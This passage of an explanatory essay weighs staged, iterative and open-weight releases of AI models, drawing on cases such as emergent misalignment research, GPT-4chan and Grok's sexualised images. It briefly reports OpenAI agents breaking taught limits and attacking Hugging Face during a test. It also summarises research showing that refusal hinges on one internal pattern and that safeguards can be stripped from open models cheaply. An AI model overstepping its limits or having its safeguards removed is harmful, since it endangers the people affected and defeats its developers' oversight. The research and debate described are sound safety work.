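Mowshowitz also doubted that a developer could rely on several layers of protection. If four independent safeguards each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. But if every attack that beats one safeguard also beats the others, one in ten gets through. Mowshowitz expected very capable models to come closer to the second case, because the skills that get around one safeguard mostly work on the rest. He suggested counting four such layers as perhaps one extra chance to stop an attack. This objection would matter even if progress were perfectly smooth, because it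 concerns the developer's ability to notice a failure and stop it.

Mowshowitz also criticized the effects of releases beyond the developer. He wrote that, whatever OpenAI learned from ChatGPT, the launch set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, brought the company much more capital and helped turn it into a product business. Releases can also help rivals copy a model and get the whole industry into the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready. A developer that counts only the direct harm from its own model leaves out these effects. Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment was primarily a business decision for OpenAI, as for its competitors, and that it was essentially a coincidence that the safety case currently supported it too.

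He also thought OpenAI was wrong to assume that AI could remain a tool under human direction, because companies that let AI act without human approval will often beat those that don't, and this competition pushes everyone to hand over more authority. One reader of Mowshowitz's post on the forum LessWrong replied that AI might only need to remain a tool until it had helped researchers solve the safety problems of more independent systems. That would require a small group of leading developers to cooperate temporarily, which is easier than getting everyone to cooperate forever. Another reader thought a pause would be easier to manage, because it is easier to tell when someone has broken a pause than when someone's AI has become more than a tool.

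### How far OpenAI has moved

In the 2025 document, OpenAI already allowed for some of these problems. It called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for future ones. It said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit access to trusted users, or release things the AI had developed rather than the AI itself. Mowshowitz acknowledged that OpenAI expected the calculation might change. He advised using iterative deployment partly to find out when to stop, which is compatible with OpenAI's reservations but goes beyond what OpenAI promised.

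OpenAI's chief scientist has since moved closer to Mowshowitz's view. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that if AI development continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the last three years. He considers generalisation the fundamental difficulty in alignment, because smarter models encounter situations less and less like their training, where developers cannot be sure that what they taught will still apply.

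In his account of the Hugging Face incident, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that OpenAI had tried to teach them in different settings. But Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to methods the company had long been developing. Together, these observations suggest that lessons carry over from one model to the next, but unevenly.

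That weaker form of continuity still favours learning from each model. It also gives developers a reason to slow down when the steps between models become large, because lessons from one model are more likely to hold for the next if the two are not very different. Pachocki wants voluntary slowdowns, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that his essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company published another post on the same day as the essay, saying that its researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves.

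### Public failures as warnings

Early release may also help by showing people what can go wrong. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI said it wanted the public and policymakers to experience the downsides of AI personally, as well as the benefits. The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* says even releases it calls reckless have "a curious up-side" in that they scare people.

The post's main example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot whose hostile behaviour soon after its launch in 2023 caused a press uproar. Some sceptics then began to take the dangers of AI more seriously. One was Russ Roberts, host of the economics podcast EconTalk, who had been highly sceptical in earlier interviews but now seemed largely won over. Another was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who still doubted that language models were really intelligent. His growing concern was more about the companies than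 about the chatbot's abilities. He was particularly worried by how quickly OpenAI and Microsoft had released their systems, and how this had pressured Google to rush out its own.

The post gives only a few cases, not a systematic survey, and it does not recommend reckless releases. Its writer hopes careless deployment will end before it is too late, and urges safety researchers to prepare for the next scare, fearing that they could handle it badly. Half the American public became more sceptical as the evidence for human-caused climate change grew stronger, and the same could happen with AI if researchers overstate their certainty or talk down to people.

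A scare is useful only if it also does little harm. Bing Chat could alarm its users, but it could only talk to them. A similar failure in an agent with access to a hospital's computers would teach the public a great deal too, but nobody would choose to accept the harm in exchange for the lesson.

Governments can learn about a danger without a public release. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* lists a May 2026 discussion of how Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not released widely, changed thinking inside the US administration. The administration was reportedly planning to vet frontier models before release. In September, Lehane announced that OpenAI now supported four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse, because of the recent jump in capabilities. The Hugging Face incident, which strongly influenced the debate, happened during testing.

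These cases suggest that disclosure can achieve much of what people expect from public failures. Still, outsiders may not believe a company's warning about a model they cannot try, while a failure that anyone can reproduce is much harder to dismiss. Many academics, for example, took the warnings about GPT-2 for publicity.

### The same tools, used sooner and more widely

Supporters of early release and supporters of staged release now use many of the same methods. OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches its High threshold, the level below Critical, until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Lehane said the company also required Astra to pass alignment tests before more of its staff could use it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases and giving some models to selected partners first, but that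 neither was stopping. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

OpenAI's enthusiasm for wide release also depends on how capable the model is. In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, it said that AI roughly as capable as the models of that time could be treated much like earlier technologies and should "diffuse everywhere". Ten months later, Lehane wrote that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress.

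The two sides still disagree about how soon and how widely to release a hosted model when the tests are reassuring but not conclusive. Supporters of staged release would keep the group of users small until more evidence comes in, while supporters of early release would open the service and monitor it, because much of the missing evidence can only come from the public. Altman says that OpenAI will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its limits as evidence builds up, which sounds like staged release, but he also expects to get some of that evidence by deploying systems and learning from how they interact with the world. A few hundred partners can find a model's common faults, but finding a fault that appears once in a million conversations takes far more users. Recruiting those users from the general public is justified only if the developer has strong reasons to think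 that such a fault would do little harm.

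## The case for open weights, and what open models have shown

Nearly everyone who uses a hosted model can only enter prompts and see the outputs. Supporters of open weights think this reveals too little about the model, and they want researchers outside the large companies to have the model itself. They also distrust letting a few companies decide who may use the most powerful systems. Critics answer that publishing a model's weights also gives them to attackers permanently, with safeguards that are easy to remove.

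### Futility and power

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, from 2021, is an early statement of the case. EleutherAI was a volunteer group building an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had decided two years earlier not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The group argued that important safety research needs large models, partly because some abilities appear only at larger sizes. It also argued that, since GPT-3 already existed and had caused no disaster, researchers could study models of that size before anyone built something truly dangerous.

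EleutherAI also thought withholding such a model was futile. It estimated that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that building such a model mostly took money. It expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors to cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and it thought nobody could keep the technology from them.

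Both figures are guesses, and the second applies better to some harms than others. A government that wants to flood a rival country with propaganda can pay for its own model. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons concerns people with little more than a science degree. They can't train a frontier model, so their access depends heavily on whether someone releases the weights of one.

The group said, however, that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because no one could know what it might be capable of. Its argument therefore covers models that resemble ones already in use, and a developer who accepted it could still hold back the first model to reach a new level of ability.

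Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, worried more about concentrated power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal to license the companies that build frontier models. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer that must prevent all misuse can therefore only keep the full model to itself and give the public a narrow service. If AI then becomes extremely powerful, the people with the full model will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and others will bribe, steal or spend their way to the same position. Howard thought this could create groups more powerful than any state.

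He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Those who cause harm would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He reasoned that a model can't hurt anyone until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. Development and use are harder to separate after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. His point about power has held up better. Altman also says he wants to spread the power of AI widely, but a company that offers only a hosted model can still decide who gets to use it.

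The same worry seems stronger outside the countries where the big companies are based. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), written by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that channeling access to advanced AI through a few cloud providers in a few countries leaves everyone else more dependent and with less visibility, without necessarily making them safer.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes the danger of advanced AI more seriously than many supporters of open models do. Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, uses Virginia Postrel's contrast between dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasis, which values stability and control. Toner thinks some proposals from the AI safety community lean too far towards stasis, including the licensing scheme Howard opposed. She would not call it a success to prevent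 a catastrophe by massively concentrating power. She thinks open models are obviously valuable for decentralised use, testing and research, but wants "some precautionary friction" before anyone openly releases a frontier model.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their advice to governments on resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like others before it and reject the view that it is an impending superintelligence.

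Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model are weak because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. The same request for a persuasive email could come from someone selling shoes or someone stealing passwords. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to honest people, but accepting them would help criminals. They therefore want the main defences to be where attacks arrive, such as email filters and browser warnings, which work the same way whether the criminal used an open model, a hosted model or no AI at all.

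The alternative, which they call nonproliferation, is to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open weights. They consider this brittle because one theft, or one discovery that makes training much cheaper, would defeat the limit, and a society that had relied on it would have neglected its other defences. They also expect it to leave more products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw would expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

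Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and legal protection for safety researchers, would help however AI develops. They put open releases in a separate group of measures, which would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue this second group cautiously and to be ready to change course.

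Resilience depends on somebody building the defences. In a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done little, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They still prefer resilience to restrictions, which they think would gain a few months at most. But resilience policies don't protect a hospital with old software if its government hasn't adopted them. The argument for releasing a strong model openly would be better if the defences were built first.

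### The letters of July 2026

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Microsoft organised an open letter in reply, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noted that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign.

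The letter goes further than earlier statements in presenting openness as a route to safety. It says closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that concentrating AI in a few of them creates single points of failure. It adds that defenders need models about as good as attackers' models. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

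Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products built on free models, so they gain from open weights whether or not openness improves safety. Others had different reasons. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* that it believed the letter's claim about safety, although it doesn't always agree with the other signatories.

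Some people accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the letter that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

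Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can put controls on these, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The disagreement is partly factual. Screening could stop a user of an open model as well as anyone else if every serious attack depends on a supplier who can check the order, but not if a good enough model can show people a way around the suppliers. Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions. This is reasonable, but the tests would have to cover what the model could do after someone modified it.

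### What the weights allow

A researcher with the weights can do at least three things that hosted services mostly don't allow.

The first is to look inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher who runs the model can record these numbers, change some of them and see how the answer changes, which gives evidence about what causes the model's behaviour. Someone who can only send questions to a hosted model may notice that it lies more often in some situations than others, but can't test an explanation by changing its activations. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about models from two years of papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Most of these findings are correlations, but of the findings that came from altering a model's internals, most used open models.

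Open weights also give researchers more control over retraining. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, but they choose the method and can refuse the data. A researcher who has the weights can train the model on any data, with any method, and stop partway through to see what has changed.

Open weights also let people repeat an experiment exactly. A company can update a hosted model without telling anyone, or retire it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published from 2018 to mid-2026. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 per cent relied on at least one version that its maker had since marked for retirement, and about a third relied on one that its maker had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut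 down. Only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so in many cases nobody can tell which model produced a result.

If a researcher reports that a hosted model deceived its users and the company then replaces the model, critics can't check whether the claim was right or whether the replacement is any better. An open model stays available for both sides to test. But most developers of open models keep their training data private, so people usually can't tell from the weights how a model came to be as it is.

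### How much research uses open models

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models for *The Use of Open Models in Research*. They sorted what researchers did into eight broad uses. Five, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, were possible only with the weights. Two more, fine-tuning and examining internals, mostly needed them. The last, prompting, works on any model, and the researchers with closed models did almost nothing else.

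Those papers cover research of all kinds, as do the figures from Dong and colleagues, who found open models in 53.6 per cent of the papers published since 2023. The closest thing to a count for safety research comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study mainly about how rarely the field considers harm to Black communities. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers by their abstracts and identified 2,182 on AI safety. Of these, 37.6 per cent analysed a model's internals, compared with 2.2 per cent of papers on AI ethics.

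Outsiders usually need an open model to analyse its internals, so this suggests that open weights support roughly a third of published safety research. The estimate is rough because Silva did not record which models were open. It may be too high, since some of the work must come from company staff studying their own models, or too low, since it leaves out people who retrained an open model without looking inside it.

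Researchers often study weak models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) examined 184 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used small, weak models even after much better open ones had come out. Small models are cheaper to run, and a university may have only a few suitable chips. So publishing the weights of a very large model doesn't by itself enable most academics to run it, although a well-funded criminal group could afford to.

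### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known findings of recent safety research, using a closed model first and open ones afterwards. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o a little further on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't warn the user. They then asked it eight selected questions about other things. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to these questions.

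They also trained a copy on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That copy did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The misaligned model seems to have learned something broader from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping. A version of the work published in Nature in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases, depending on the model.

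Betley and colleagues ran the main experiment through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to GPT-4o's weights. They repeated it on several open models and generally found a weaker effect. At that point, the open models had served only to check that the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI's models.

Open models became more important when researchers tried to explain the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in much smaller open models, including one with only half a billion parameters, by training them on bad advice about subjects such as medicine. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, the same group compared a misaligned model's activations with the original's and found a single pattern that accounted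 for much of the difference. Removing it largely stopped the bad behaviour, even in models that had learned it from different data.

OpenAI staff reached a similar explanation for GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found internal features linked to toxic characters that became more active in the misaligned models. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to realign a model. They could do this work on a closed model because they worked for the company that owned it, while outsiders had to use open ones. The two groups' explanations broadly agree, which makes both more believable.

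*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that, in every one, refusing a request depended mostly on a single pattern of internal activity. Changing that pattern could make a model comply with requests it normally refused, or refuse harmless ones. The finding helps explain why training a model to refuse is such a shallow protection, and it also helped people who wanted to remove that protection.

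### Taking the safeguards off

Removing a model's safeguards costs very little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several experiments. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. In another, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals, so a business could damage the safeguards without meaning to. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can Open Weight Models Ever Be Safe* reports that thousands of copies of advanced open models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face. Many users therefore don't need to remove the safeguards themselves.

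Hosted models have a version of this problem. Another group in the same collection used a company's fine-tuning service to remove the protections of its closed model. But the company runs that service, so it can inspect the training data, close the account and delete the altered model. Nobody can do the same for a downloaded copy, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the filters around such a copy trivial to disable.

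A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore judge the model by what it could do for a capable person who had removed its safeguards, not by how it behaves with them on. OpenAI tried to estimate this in August 2025, before it published two open models called gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how the company's staff, acting as attackers, trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, with suitable tools.

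Even then, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both subjects. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other developers' open models, but it was not a substantial advance on those models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting the refusals. OpenAI had more skill and computing power than most attackers, so it probably found more than they would have at the time. But OpenAI ran the test only once, while the weights remain available permanently, and people now have better training methods and better tools to attach to the model than OpenAI's staff had in August 2025. The result is also weak evidence about newer systems. A model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed above even its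 Critical threshold for cyberattacks, could not pass the same test.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is an example of reasoning about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for this. An analyst identifies a threat, then works out how much of it exists without open models and what defences are already in place. The analyst then asks how much risk open models add, how easily people could defend against that added risk, and which assumptions are uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example shows how this works.

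| Question | Answer for phishing emails |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | Criminals use an open model to write messages that trick people into giving up passwords |
| How much of it exists anyway? | A great deal; criminals write such messages by hand, and hosted models will write persuasive emails for anyone who says they are marketing |
| What defences exist? | Email filters, browser warnings, protections in the operating system, staff training |
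| What do open models add? | Large numbers of cheap, personal messages from a model that nobody monitors |
| How hard is the addition to defend against? | Fairly easy for single messages, since filters can judge an email without knowing who wrote it |
| What is uncertain? | Whether agents that research their victims and run whole campaigns would overwhelm those defences |

The marginal risk of an open model depends on the misuse, so measuring it doesn't favour openness by design. An open model adds very little for someone writing a single phishing email. It may add more for someone running a whole campaign, because a company that hosts a model might notice an account researching thousands of strangers. The result would be worse still for fake sexual images of real people, which harm the victim as soon as they circulate, and no filter on anyone's computer can undo that harm.

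The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of scientists wrote for governments, describes a high-level consensus among experts that open models should be judged by how much risk they add. But when Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, they found too little research to say how much that was.

The method can miss risk that builds up over time, because each open release becomes part of the existing tools against which developers compare the next one. Ten developers could each truthfully say that their own model added little risk, even if the ten releases together added a lot. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by setting its thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. A developer of open models could report both how much risk its release adds to last month's level and how much the whole series of releases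 has added since it began.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove the safeguards a developer adds at the end of training, the developer can try keeping dangerous material out of the training data instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a project by EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They filtered out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

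The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects but did just as well on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The models resisted this far better than models protected by the usual methods, which act after the main training. An attacker needs only a few examples to teach a model to stop refusing, because the knowledge is still there, but teaching it a subject it has never seen takes much more data and skill.

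Filtering left an important gap, because a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and an agent that searches the web may find it there. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Weapons biology is a fairly narrow subject that most users never ask about, but the skills needed for a cyberattack are largely those of a good programmer, and filtering them out would leave a developer with a much worse product.

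The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says filtering can prevent misuse of open models more robustly than other methods, but calls protections for open models immature overall. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay from March 2026, points out that researchers have tested filtering only at a relatively small scale. A model hundreds of times larger might work out some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Amodei mentions modular training as another promising approach, and Anthropic has worked on it with the company AE Studio.

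*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for frontier open models. Buyers rarely notice that a model is hard to turn into a weapon, though they do notice when it is bad at chemistry.

### Which findings needed open weights

Supporters of open weights tend to count all of this research in their favour, but it needed different kinds of access.

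| Finding | What the researchers needed | Would a hosted model have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on flawed code can make a model broadly misaligned | To fine-tune a model and question it | Yes, and Betley and colleagues used one |
| One internal pattern accounts for much of that misalignment | To read and change a model's activations | Only with access that companies rarely give outsiders |
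| Refusal depends on one pattern in 13 different models | The same, for models from several developers | Only if several companies had agreed |
| Safeguards come off a downloaded model for under $200 | The weights | No, since the finding is about downloaded models |
| gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after hostile training | The weights, before anyone else had them | OpenAI did the work itself before publishing |
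| Filtered training data makes a model harder to misuse | To train models from scratch | No, and other developers' open weights would not have been enough either |

The discovery of emergent misalignment thus supports letting outsiders fine-tune hosted models, but it does little to support open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning access as a level between ordinary use and open weights. This access gives researchers much of what they want while the company keeps control.

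Research on model internals makes a stronger case for open weights, but how much it needs them depends partly on what access companies choose to offer. *NNsight and NDIF* describes a shared service that lets researchers examine and alter the internals of large models running on someone else's computers. The models on it are open, but a company could build a similar service for a closed model. Miller and colleagues say companies withhold such access mainly to protect their intellectual property, competitive position and revenue.

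A researcher using such a service would still need the company's permission, and would lose access if the company retired the model or disliked the project. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists verifying developers' claims among the main benefits of open weights. Outsiders can do this much more freely with a copy that nobody can take back.

Much of this research could also wait until a model's weights are released. The forum post *Does Progress in AI Safety Require Progress in AI* rated safety papers by how far they depended on capable models. Only 6.5 per cent depended on frontier models in 2023, and 1.9 per cent in 2025, although better models often helped. A developer could therefore offer a new model as a hosted service first, test it as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, and publish the weights later without much loss to most researchers. This is close to the friction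 Toner wants and compatible with the limit EleutherAI set for itself. The wait would delay research on faults that only the newest models have. Such work is rare, but it was more common among the most cited quarter of the papers, where 7.3 per cent depended on frontier models.

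## The charge that fast release is reckless

Critics call fast release reckless because a developer that releases a model early gets the revenue, the publicity and most of the lessons, while much of any harm the model does falls on other people. Many of those people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and some have never used the model.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about AI's potential danger to humanity, criticised OpenAI in March 2025 after it published its statement on safety and alignment. Nolan reported that he called the company's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could do the same. He warned that a gradual rollout may expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has fully dealt with it. He also saw the approach as part of a wider push by OpenAI to minimise government oversight. In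 the same article, Gary Marcus called the statement an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without first testing it properly in isolation.

Chaudhry's comparison with other industries is only partly right. Before a drug company can sell a new medicine, it must test it on volunteers who know the risks, but a software company can redesign an app that hundreds of millions of people use without asking them. AI companies have mostly released models the way software companies release apps. The comparison with medicine makes more sense as models become able to do serious damage.

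### Three complaints

"Reckless" can mean several things here, and a developer might be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

| Complaint | What would support it | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| People did not consent | Those at risk did not know about the risk, or could not refuse it | Honest warnings, a way to opt out, or rules from a government that answers to them |
| The harm was foreseeable | The developer knew about it, or ordinary testing would have revealed it | Fixing the fault before release |
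| Competition cut testing short | Testers got less time than they needed because a rival was close | A minimum standard that binds the rivals too |

Consent is the hardest of these to apply. Users of a chatbot accept its terms of service, but few people read them, and a child can't meaningfully agree to them. Someone whose photograph a stranger uploads has agreed to nothing. Yet no technology could pass a test that required everyone's consent. Pedestrians don't consent to cars, but they can vote out the government that makes the laws on who may drive and how fast, and they have a right to compensation from a driver who injures them.

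So the lack of individual consent matters less where a public authority has set rules and injured people can get compensation. This connects Chaudhry's two criticisms, that companies experiment on the public and that they resist oversight, because oversight is the usual substitute for individual consent.

### Testing time at OpenAI

The best-known evidence that competition shortened testing is a single newspaper story, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (11 April 2025), which reported that testers feared OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. The story cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess new models.

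Testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a source who said some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Another source, who knew about the testing of OpenAI's o3 model, said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. The source thought demand was pushing OpenAI to release models sooner, and called that reckless. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some researchers inside the company believed it no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

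OpenAI answered that automating some of its tests had saved time, and that it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and reduced those risks. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

Automation is a fair answer for some kinds of testing. A program can put a hundred thousand questions to a model overnight. But automation can't speed up a trial that measures whether beginners do better laboratory work with a model's help, and a red team needs time with a model to find its less obvious faults. If GPT-4's dangerous abilities really took two months to find, a few days of testing would have missed them unless OpenAI's methods had improved a great deal. The Financial Times' sources were anonymous, though, and the other outlets repeated its reporting without independently confirming it.

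Former staff had made similar complaints under their own names. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, left in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it the 20 per cent of computing power the company had promised for safety work.

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was willing to give up a planned launch, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had released GPT-6 Astra to the public 27 days after the first alarm over the model. That interval doesn't show how long testers had with it, but it is far shorter than the six months for GPT-4, a much weaker system.

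Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight US states filed on 14 October 2026. The states allege, among other things, that OpenAI has rushed from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing. Their examples include dangerous medical advice and conversations that encourage delusions. A company could spend months testing whether its model can hack into power stations and still know little about how it responds to a frightened person.

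### GPT-4chan

The clearest case of an experiment on people who hadn't agreed to it was run by one man, not by companies racing each other. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned EleutherAI's open model GPT-J on millions of posts from a 4chan forum notorious for racist and extremist content. In June he let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the same forum unsupervised, without telling the other users that it was a machine. He also published the model's weights on Hugging Face.

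Kilcher said he wanted to see how the model would behave in a real setting and to start a debate. In the debate that followed, more than 300 people signed a petition condemning the deployment. After its chief executive joined the discussion, Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it.

Kilcher could have read the model's output in private to learn that training it on hateful posts would make it write hateful posts. Only the live forum could show whether real users would notice the bot and how they would react, but a university researcher would normally need an ethics committee's approval before deceiving people to find out.

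How much harm the bot did is less clear. The board was already full of such material, so regular visitors may hardly have noticed the addition. The published weights could matter for longer, since people may still have copies from before Hugging Face closed the page.

### Grok and sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, on 29 December 2025 X offered users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Many used it to produce sexualised images of women and children.

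The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It scaled up the results and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 showed children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, counting only images of women.

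Neither figure measures how many people were pictured against their will. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as in sexual poses, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show willing adults, or people who don't exist. But even if one in ten showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in under two weeks.

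The harm was easy to predict. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, cites research that puts non-consensual pornography at up to 95 per cent of all deepfakes online. Stability AI had already shipped its image generator with a filter aimed mostly at sexual content in 2022. A tester with a photograph of a consenting adult colleague could have found the fault in an afternoon, without a public release.

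X had a legal duty to look for such risks, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the dangers their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Suzanne Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports under that law and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it.

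She also cites internal documents, first reported by the Washington Post, as evidence that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Other claims in her article, including the accusation that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images, come from lawsuits and remain unproved. She concludes that xAI removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

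X first responded publicly by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Those users were to blame for their requests, but the company could stop all such requests at once. It eventually did much of that by limiting the feature to paying users on 9 January and adding technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. At CCDH's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, each day of delay before the first restriction added more than 270,000 images.

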